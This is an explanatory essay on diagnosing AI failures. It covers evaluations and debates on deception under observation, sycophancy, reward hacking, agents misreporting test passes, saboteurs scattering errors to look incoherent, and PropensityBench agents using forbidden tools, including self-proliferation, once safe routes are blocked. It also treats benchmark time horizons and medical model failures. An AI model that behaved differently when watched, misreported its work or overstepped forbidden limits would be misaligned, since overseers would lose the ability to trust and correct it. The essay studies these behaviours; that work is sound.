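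Young describes the difference with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing tells you about another. In confusion, the agent's goal has little mutual information with the goal its owner intended. In deception, the agent's goal has little mutual information with what it does while someone is observing it. The most practical of the proposed measures is

*I*(*B*; *O* | *A*)

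where *B* is the agent's behavior, *O* is whether anyone is observing it and *A* is its goal. This is zero for Alpha, which plants tulips whether or not the owner is there. If Beta's owner is there half the time, a glance at the flower beds reveals whether the owner is present, which is worth one full bit. Young therefore recommends evaluating agents at unpredictable times and in ways they cannot detect. With only a limited view of an agent's behavior, Young concedes, it may be impossible to tell which problem it has.

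The same ambiguity affects familiar findings such as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. A model may do this because it has learned to value agreement, or because it has the correct answer available but flatters the people who rate it. Young points out that the usual experiments record only what models do under observation, so their results fit both explanations.

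Both gardeners can garden, so both cases are objective failures, and Young's measure mostly helps to tell one kind of objective failure from another. It could even mislead someone looking for incapacity, because a forgetful gardener that stays on track only when its owner is there to remind it would also have a better-looking garden during visits. Another limitation is that several of Young's quantities involve the agent's goal. If a single agent's goal never changes, there is no variation for mutual information to measure. Investigators would have to compare many agents and know each one's goal, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be determined from behavior. The effect of observation is easier to study, since investigators can vary what a single agent has reason to believe about being watched.

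### Eighteen errors out of 20

Putting assumptions into numbers makes it easier to see how much depends on them. Suppose a coding agent tests its own work and reports how many tests passed, and that more passes mean a higher score for the agent. An audit finds 20 false reports, of which 18 raise the score. The investigator assumes that an agent with the wrong objective, a high score, would err in its own favor 90 percent of the time, and that an incompetent agent would do so 50 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second, is

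(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁸ × (0.1 / 0.5)² ≈ 1,570

The evidence favors the wrong objective over incompetence by about 1,570 to 1. An investigator who initially thought incompetence was 100 times more likely would still favor the wrong objective by nearly 16 to 1.

This result depends mostly on the 50 percent figure, which is easy to doubt. An error that lowers the score makes working code look broken, so the agent will probably check again and find its mistake, but it has no reason to check when an error raises the score. If 80 percent of an incompetent agent's uncaught errors are in its favor as a result, the ratio drops to about 2 to 1.

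The calculation also treats the errors as independent. If one faulty line in a script caused all 18 favorable errors, they count as a single piece of evidence worth 1.8 to 1. The two unfavorable errors would then outweigh it, and the evidence as a whole would favor incompetence by about 14 to 1.

A third hypothesis makes the cause even harder to identify. The agent may wrongly believe that a skipped test counts as a pass. If this false belief also puts 90 percent of the errors in the agent's favor, the likelihood ratio between the false belief and the wrong objective is exactly 1. Another 2,000 reports of the same kind would not change the ratio, because each report would be equally likely under both hypotheses.

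To tell a false belief from a wrong objective, the investigator needs a case in which the false belief lowers the agent's score. For example, the agent could be asked to find failing tests in someone else's code and earn a point for each one it reports. If it mistakes skipped tests for passes, it will report too few failures and earn fewer points. If its objective is a high score, it should report too many. Suppose only 10 percent of errors would favor the agent under the false belief, while 90 percent still would under the wrong objective. Each error that lowers the agent's score then favors the false belief by 9 to 1, and two independent ones favor it by 81 to 1, which is stronger evidence than thousands of the earlier errors could provide.

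### Measuring whether errors repeat

Besides the direction of the errors, the pattern includes whether the model makes the same mistake when it repeats a task. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that an AI system could be misaligned because it narrowly pursues the wrong goal or because it pursues no consistent goal. He thought worries about advanced AI focused too much on the first possibility, given that humans, who seem to be the smartest creatures around, are often "a hot mess".

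In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually compare many models trained on different data in this way, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared repeated runs of one fixed model. They then added up the variance and the error over all questions and defined

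error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The result lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the model gives the same answer on every attempt, so it repeats any mistake. At 1, all of the error comes from variation between attempts.

An answer to a question with three options can be written as three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. If the correct answer is A, it is written (1, 0, 0), and error can be measured by squared distance. A model that always picks B answers (0, 1, 0), which differs from the correct answer by 1 in two places. Its squared bias is therefore 2, and its variance is 0 because its answer never changes. A model that guesses evenly has an average answer of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so its squared bias is (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)², or about 0.67. Each guess is as far from this average as the correct answer is, so the model's variance is also about 0.67, and its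 error-incoherence is 0.5.

| Behavior on the question | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly among A, B and C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Gives each option a probability of one-third, every time | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks A 90 percent of the time, B and C 5 percent each | 0.015 | 0.185 | 0.93 |

A model that guesses at random scores only 0.5 for incoherence, however many options there are, because failing to favor the correct answer counts as bias. An equally uninformed model that gives every option the same probability each time scores 0. The model that is nearly always right has the highest score. A high score therefore means only that a model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, not that it makes many of them.

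For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They report that squared error gave qualitatively similar results.

### What repeated runs showed

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models with up to 32 billion parameters from the open Qwen3 family. The models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and general-knowledge questions from MMLU. They also repaired real software in SWE-bench and answered questions about their own attitudes, for instance toward being disconnected. Except where noted, the researchers collected at least 30 responses to each question. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they used ten random sets of example questions in the prompt and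 ran the model three times with each set. For the software repairs, they recorded which of the project's automated tests the new code passed in each run.

On every task and for all of these models, errors were more incoherent when the model had reasoned longer or taken more actions. Models tend to reason longest about hard questions, so difficulty might explain this. The researchers therefore split the runs on each science question and each software task at the median length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent.

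This controls for difficulty, but it does not show that long reasoning makes models erratic. For many questions, a short argument may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the question. And when the researchers set the models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. The correlation is solid, but its cause is unclear.

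The results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the study reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On easy questions, their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Both bias and variance fell as models grew, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

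The researchers found a similar result in an artificial experiment, where they trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Larger models came closer to the lowest point on average, but individual runs still strayed.

They also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance shrank in proportion to the size of the group, as theory predicts, and the bias did not change. This suggests a simple check when investigating a failure. If a majority vote over many runs gives the right answer, the model could do the task and was merely unreliable. For example, a model that answers correctly in 70 percent of independent runs will be right in about 92 percent of votes among 11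 runs. If the vote is wrong, the cause is still unknown. Like picking the best of many attempts, voting does not solve the problem where actions cannot be undone.

Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced systems working on long tasks will cause industrial accidents more often than they will consistently pursue a wrong goal, except when training instilled that goal. They divide bias into two components, the model's average departure from the training objective and that objective's departure from what the designers intended. As models improve, variance and the first component should both shrink toward zero, and a badly specified objective would then cause most of the remaining error. They therefore want more research on reward hacking (scoring well by a route the designers did not want). But they believe their own tasks had almost none of the second component, so their experiments can't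 show how common such failures are.

### Does bias indicate a wrong goal?

The forecast of industrial accidents depends on treating bias as a sign of a wrong goal and variance as a sign of no consistent goal, but either inference can be wrong.

A model can make the same error every time out of ignorance. If its training data contained the wrong dose for a medicine, it may give that dose in all 30 runs. The error is pure bias, yet the model has no objective that the wrong dose would serve. RobertM, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, raised a similar objection in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a lack of propensity. In the experiment with the bowl-shaped function, the smaller models had a large bias because they could not follow the path, and nobody would call them misaligned for that.

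Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found this confusing, since a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way and a lack of ability could be one cause. His definition fairly describes what the experiment measured. It also supports RobertM's objection. If bias covers tendencies with any cause, a failure dominated by bias need not be misalignment, although the paper equates the two.

Variance is no better as evidence that a model has no fixed goal. A saboteur that answers correctly nine times out of ten to avoid suspicion, and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, would produce the last row of the table above, with an error-incoherence of 0.93. So would an honest model that occasionally makes mistakes. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomize, so even a perfect player would look highly incoherent. In poker, for example, a player who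 always bluffs in the same situations is easy to beat.

RobertM also complained that the paper basically assumes away models that scheme against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, because a schemer would consistently bring about a particular unwanted outcome, which counts as bias. This is true if the researchers measure the outcome the schemer wants. But an agent that wants to delay a software project could break a different part of the code each time. A record of which tests pass would show scattered errors, while a record of the release date would show the same delay in every run. To pick the right record, the researchers would need some idea of the agent's goal beforehand.

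Another commenter defended the paper more modestly. A very capable system with the wrong objective could usually find the best action for that objective and would have little reason to vary it, so its failures should mostly be consistent. Mostly scattered failures would therefore be some evidence against a wrong objective. This argument is sensible, but it requires an estimate of how often each kind of system produces scattered errors, which the paper doesn't give. The commenter called the paper's results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

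### The share of the error and its size

RobertM also objected to the word "incoherence", because under the paper's definition a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be hugely incoherent even though it hardly ever makes a mistake, and a broken model that gives the same output to every input would be perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model. He answered that the first model would be a much better one to have, because any goal it pursued against its training would at least differ between runs. He stressed that the measure concerns how errors divide between bias and variance, not how many there are. Developers work hard to reduce the number of errors, he wrote, but do not apply the same pressure to how they divide.

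In high-stakes use, the number of errors matters at least as much as whether they are scattered or come from a consistent bias. A patient given the wrong drug is no safer because the model would have chosen a different wrong drug on another run. The type of error matters more when many copies of a model are at work, because a shared bias affects every copy at once, while scattered errors may partly cancel out or at least attract attention when the copies disagree.

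They also disagreed about model size. RobertM thought the abstract gave too much prominence to settings in which larger models were more incoherent, since in most experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the balance depends on how the experiments are weighed, and that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. But one of those two is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed. It measures opinions about coherence in the everyday sense, so it is not evidence about error-incoherence. Without the survey, the comparison consists of one mixed result and one artificial task, which fits the abstract's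 more cautious statement that the effect of size depends on the experiment.

A member of the research team conceded in the comments that the word had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team then revised its blog post to clarify that it discussed only the makeup of errors, and Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the sloppy parts of the first version. He still considers the link between longer tasks and more incoherent errors extremely robust.

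Errors can also vary across models and prompts, as well as across repeated runs of one prompt. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compares language models' ratings of classroom transcripts with a measure of how much the teaching actually helped the students. It divides the squared error into shares from the transcript, the item being rated, the model, the prompt and combinations of these. A large share for the prompt suggests that better wording would fix much of the problem. An error that persists across models and prompts may come from a bias the models share, or from material that is hard to judge. An investigator could likewise vary what the agent stands to gain. If the coding agent overstates whichever result earns points, passes or failures, however the instructions are worded, neither carelessness nor a fixed belief about skipped tests explains the errors well.

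## What can a benchmark score say about a failure in use?

People who investigate a failure often start with the model's benchmark scores, because these exist before any record of its behavior in use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose a model reads 98 percent of the X-rays in a test correctly and then misses a fracture in a hospital. One investigator might say that the model clearly had the skill, so something else went wrong, while another might say that the test was too easy. They can't settle the disagreement from the score alone.

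### High scores and low ones

A high score shows that the model can do tasks like those in the test, which rules out the explanation that it never could. This holds only if the model did not see the answers in training or satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, removed 15 of the 170 software tasks in its own collection and changed another 53, generally because they had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to pass by reward hacking.

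A model that earned its benchmark score fairly can still fail in use. The job may be longer than the test. If a model gets each step right 98 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step job correctly 67 percent of the time. The job may also require tools that the test did not include. Rare cases hardly affect a score. If two X-rays out of 1,000 show an unusual fracture, a model that always misses it loses only 0.2 percentage points.

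A low score is ambiguous too, because the test may be at fault. METR compared two software frameworks for running its tasks and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the older one. On the same tasks, o3's estimated time horizon (a measure of task length explained below) was 94 minutes in one framework and 78 in the other. A model may also have the skill and not use it, as Codex did when it copied the bugs in its prompt. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill until someone has seriously tried to elicit it.

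### Two hundred failures with no change in the model

A model that is 98 percent accurate on a test should fail in about 200 of 10,000 similar cases, even if it has exactly the objective its designers intended. To blame a distribution shift or a wrong goal, an investigator has to show that there were more failures than that, or that some were of a kind that ordinary unreliability would not produce.

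If the errors are independent, the count will typically vary by about 14 in either direction. A hospital that counts 260 failures has seen more than chance would explain, if the model's true accuracy was 98 percent. But if that figure came from 490 correct answers out of 500, the true accuracy could reasonably lie between 96.4 and 98.9 percent, which would mean 110 to 360 failures. The hospital should find out how large the test was before it looks for a change in its patients.

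A real shift in the mix of cases can also raise the number of failures without making the model worse at anything. Suppose that 5 percent of the test X-rays came from young children, and that the model read 70 percent of those correctly and 99.5 percent of the others, for an overall accuracy of about 98 percent. In a hospital where 20 percent of the X-rays come from young children, its accuracy would be 93.6 percent, and it would misread about 640 of every 10,000 X-rays. The hospital could have predicted this from its own patient mix and separate test scores for young children and other patients.

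### What a demand for reliability costs

METR's measurements give an idea of how much less a model can do if it has to be reliable. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80 percent horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed four times out of five. Length here means the time a human expert needs to complete the task. The models usually finish several times faster.

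To estimate the horizons, METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. One can write this curve as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*)ᵏ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *T* is the 50 percent horizon and *k* describes how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Two published horizons are enough to work out *k* and extend the curve to higher reliability.

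GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 16 hours, according to *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus), and an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam).

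| Model | 50 percent | 80 percent | 99 percent, if the curve holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | about 30 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | about 4 hours | about 10 minutes |

The last column is an extrapolation, and METR does not publish 99 percent horizons. It explains that measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if the scoring is wrong on two tasks in 100, even a perfect model can't score above 98 percent.

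The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026) statistically reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Within that range, requiring slightly more reliability could shorten a model's horizon from half an hour to a few minutes.

Marcus objects that a graph based on 50 percent success does not address reliable performance. He is right that a hospital can't use such a graph to decide what to delegate. But reliability has been improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. METR has found similar trends at 50 and 80 percent success and expects the same at higher success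 rates.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50 percent horizon. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Consistent failure on a task suggests a missing skill or a broken test, while mixed results suggest unreliability. METR normally runs each task six times, which is limited evidence that a model will always succeed or always fail. A model with a 90 percent chance of success would pass all six runs more than half the time.

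METR published an update with much longer tasks in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand. If the working week refers to 50 percent success, and the 50 percent horizon is still four or five times as long as the 80 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon would be about one working day.

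All of these lengths are rough. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed its tasks. The human times are also uncertain. In the January version, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

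ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human task times would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 if it were as large as the typical difference between people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better for tracking progress than for deciding how long a task to give a model.

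### Real work is messier

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear goals that a program can check. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole. For example, code might pass every test, but a colleague would send it back because nobody else could maintain it.

*Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the benchmark, quotes the researchers' own list of differences between their tasks and real ones. The tasks involve no other agents, rarely require a model to conserve a limited resource, and rarely punish mistakes. The last difference is especially important for high-stakes use. An agent that deletes a file in a test can often restore it and still pass, so its score would not show that it deletes files carelessly.

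Records from actual work are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on how its staff use coding agents, estimates that between March and October 2026 the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them.

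Naam used data of this kind to estimate 80 percent horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. He found that the horizons predicted from a general index of AI capability were 41 times as long as his estimate for Google and 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI.

Part of this gap comes from how the tasks were timed. METR's times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might then take a contractor 2 hours and 40 minutes. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave large gaps, of about fourfold and threefold.

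The remaining gap could come from skills that the benchmark leaves out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest weak judgment, which high scores on coding tasks would not reveal. They are not evidence that the models were pursuing a different objective.

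### Equal scores, different behavior

Suppose a hospital has two models with identical test scores. It can't assume that they will behave in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this problem in models that make predictions, such as whether a scan shows a disease. Training usually looks for a predictor *f* with a low average error,

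*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

where *X* is the input, *Y* is the correct answer, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction and E is the average over the kinds of cases in the training data. Developers then test *f* on similar cases that they set aside at random.

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors with about the same low error. As with goal misgeneralization, the training data do not determine which one it returns. That may depend on details such as the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting parameters.

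D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between the training data and the intended use. As an example of a mismatch, they mention a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs did not show. If so, the most accurate predictor on those photographs had to use the ink, and any well-trained copy would have learned to use it.

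Now suppose the photographs had contained enough information to identify every cancer without the ink. A model could then get the same score by examining the lesion or by looking for ink, and the seed might determine which it learned. This would be underspecification, meaning that the data would allow the right solution without favoring it.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by training several copies of a model that differ only in their random seed and giving each one a stress test, which checks behavior the ordinary test does not cover. If all the copies do equally badly on photographs without ink, they probably learned from the data to rely on it. If some do well and others badly, the training procedure was underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

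They describe three types of stress test. One scores groups of cases separately, which would have revealed the problem with children's X-rays above. Another uses data from a different source, such as images from a different scanner. The most specific type changes one feature of a case and compares the model's two answers, so it could show whether erasing the ink changes a diagnosis.

None of these tests measures whether a copy that relies on the ink can recognize cancer without it. To find out, researchers would have to try to elicit the skill, for example by lightly fine-tuning the copy on photographs without ink.

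### Three failures in medicine

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, a team led by Wong tested the model on patients at their own institution and found that it did worse than Epic had reported.

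Studies of such models usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC of Epic's first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations, so in one of them the model did slightly worse than guessing.

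*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Epic had compared the model's predictions with labels not based on clinical criteria, and the model did not generalize well to other hospitals. Poor labels are a misspecified objective, while poor performance in a new hospital may be a capability failure under distribution shift.

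Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals could tune on their own patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it also used a standard clinical definition of sepsis and a different kind of algorithm. Wong and colleagues scored 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four US health systems with both versions. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The comparison shows that the new version is better, but not which of the faults had mattered most, because Epic changed several things at once.

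The researchers also checked whether the new version's predictions merely reflected what doctors already suspected. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or certain tests, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that the predictions do not depend only on doctors' suspicions.

Even a high AUROC did not make the alerts reliable. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the AUROC was 0.92, only about 2 percent of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of those cases, 10,000 visits would produce about 110 correct alerts and roughly 400 false ones. Across the four systems, between 74 and 87 percent of flagged visits did not involve sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases also ranged from a risk score of 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could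 miss many patients or get far too many alerts.

Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model locally and limit repeated alerts. By August 2025, 95 health organizations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

The evidence was much clearer for the care-management algorithm that rated Black patients as less sick than equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) could compare its scores both with what patients later cost and with how ill they were. The algorithm predicted cost well, so poor predictive skill was an unlikely explanation. The errors appeared when the researchers compared the scores with illness, which was what the hospitals cared about. This suggested that the problem was the developers' choice of cost as the target. Training a more accurate predictor of cost would not have helped, and when the researchers worked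 with the manufacturer on a target that included health, the disparity shrank considerably.

More recently, Bean and colleagues found that language models given complete descriptions of medical situations usually identified the relevant conditions. Members of the public who consulted the same models about the same situations identified the conditions much less often, and did no better than a control group that used their usual sources.

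The medical situations were the same, so harder diseases can't explain the difference. In the conversations, people often left out important details, and the models sometimes gave them a mixture of good and bad suggestions. These losses multiply. As an invented example, suppose a model identifies 90 percent of conditions from a complete description, but people mention the decisive symptom only 60 percent of the time and then pick the right suggestion 70 percent of the time. If the model can't succeed without that symptom, only about 38 percent of people will end up with the right answer.

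This failure is hard to classify as a fault in the model's objective or in its medical knowledge. A good doctor would have asked about the missing symptom. The models may have lacked that skill, which written descriptions don't test, or they may have had it and not used it. One could check by instructing the models to ask questions before they answer and seeing whether the people they advise do better. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test such systems with real users before releasing them to the public.

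## What changes when a model is put under pressure?

Ordinary tests give a model little reason to break a rule, so a model that would break one to meet a deadline can score the same as a model that would not. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving each model the same task repeatedly and changing only the pressure, such as a deadline, a threat or a blocked route.

Researchers measure a model's propensity, which is how often it takes a certain kind of action when it is able both to take it and to refrain. A model that has never broken into a server may not know how, so researchers have to make sure it can do either. Suppose an agent uses a forbidden tool in 2 percent of runs without a deadline and in 40 percent of runs with one. It evidently knew how to avoid the tool, because it nearly always did so without a deadline. The deadline must have changed what the agent did with its abilities,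 unless it made the agent less able.

### A safe tool and a forbidden one

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models by giving them simulated tools for dangerous actions that they might not manage unaided. Each scenario gives the model a workplace role, a task and two tools that can complete it. The safe tool requires inputs that the model must first look up, while the forbidden tool requires none. The researchers tell the model that both tools achieve the same result, but they also name the forbidden tool, warn against using it and describe the harm that would follow.

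The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and "self-proliferation", where an agent copies itself, gathers resources or takes control of other agents. Pairing each scenario with each of six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tests.

Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, which the researchers attribute to the system behind the tool rather than the call. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly intense messages about time, money, scarce resources, threats to its own survival, offers of more power, or a lack of oversight, depending on the kind of pressure. Deadlines, for example, shrink from more than six months to less than an hour. The messages begin as automated notifications and later come from executives and board members. The agent has up to 12 turns before the first message and after each later one. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden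 tool or gets through all the messages.

The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent used the forbidden tool at least once:

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, harmless tool names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
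| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

All 12 models used the forbidden tool more often under pressure. When pressured, they used it in an average of 56 percent of cybersecurity scenarios and 53 percent of self-proliferation scenarios, compared with 44 percent in chemical security and 34 percent in biological security. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that models trained on a lot of code spot shortcuts in computer systems more easily, and that safety training may not have covered self-proliferation. They don't test either explanation.

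### More pressure or more chances?

The runs with pressure were also much longer. The figure without pressure covers at most 12 turns, while the figure with pressure covers up to 156, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counts. Some of the increase may come from the extra opportunities. If an agent has a constant chance *p* of using the tool at each of the 13 levels (one without pressure and 12 with it), the formula for repeated attempts puts its chance of using it at least once at

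1 − (1 − *p*)¹³

For GPT-4o, *p* was 4.7 percent, which gives 46.5 percent. The researchers found 46.1.

This limit is the most that repetition could explain, because it assumes that all scenarios are equally tempting. If GPT-4o always used the forbidden tool in the same few scenarios and never in the rest, repeating them would not raise its rate. Only one of the 12 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, clearly exceeded its limit of 39 percent, with a rate of 77.8 percent.

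More than 90 percent of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages mattered. But GPT-4o also gave up at about half of the levels, and an agent that has given up starts working again when it receives a new message, so a neutral message might have had the same effect. The six kinds of pressure also had broadly similar effects within each domain, which suggests that their content did not matter a great deal. A run of the same length with 12 neutral messages would show how much of the increase comes from pressure and how much from asking again.

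### Finishing the job or obeying the limit

Sehwag and colleagues deliberately made the forbidden tool the only way to finish the task, because an agent with a working safe tool would never have to choose between using the forbidden one and leaving the task unfinished. The test can seem rigged, but the agent can still respond correctly by stopping and reporting that the task can't be done safely. If an agent gives up, the simulation moves on to the next, more urgent message. An agent that refuses ten times and then uses the forbidden tool therefore counts the same as one that uses it at once. GPT-4o gave up more often than any other model but still used the forbidden tool in nearly half of the scenarios.

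The test measures whether a model puts finishing a task above obeying a limit. It doesn't show that models prefer the harmful, forbidden tool when the safe one works. In the runs that ended in a violation, the models had tried the safe tool about three times on average. They most often explained their choice by saying that the forbidden tool was necessary to complete the task.

This is still useful to know for high-stakes work, because permitted routes do get blocked in practice. If an agent's designers wanted it to stop, and it could have but did not, the failure lies in its objective. It is clear in most of the scenarios, but not all, that the designers wanted the agent to stop. The messages about weak oversight also blur the rules. At their most intense, they describe nearly all policies as ambiguous and exempt the agent from any consequences. An agent that uses the tool after reading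 this may have concluded that the ban no longer applied.

### The same tool with a harmless name

The researchers also gave the forbidden tools harmless names. For example, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool still did the same thing, and the warning still named it and described the same consequences. o4-mini's rate of forbidden tool use rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. The models that had looked safest changed most, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which already used the forbidden tool in most scenarios, barely changed.

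Sehwag and colleagues call this shallow alignment, meaning that the models react to alarming words rather than to consequences. If a model had weighed the consequences described in the warning, the name should have made little difference.

But a failure of memory could produce the same result. An alarming tool name reminds the agent of the warning, while a harmless one requires it to remember which tool the warning was about. o4-mini's violations under harmless names came at pressure level 1.5 on average, so it had fairly little time to forget. When the researchers asked whether the rules permitted the forbidden tools, the models answered no in more than 99 percent of cases on average, which is good evidence that they had understood the rules. The evidence would be stronger if a model gave the same answer just before it used a forbidden tool with a harmless name.

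### Telling a lie from a mistake

A model that makes a false statement may be lying or mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by comparing what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure in a separate conversation. The researchers first ask about a fact neutrally three times and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions as a check. They then put the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement for an organization that the truth would embarrass. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, whether or not the belief is true.

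Take the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 percent. These answers are invented:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Belief | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4 percent | 11.4 percent | Accurate | Honest |
| 11.4 percent | 4 percent | Accurate | Lie |
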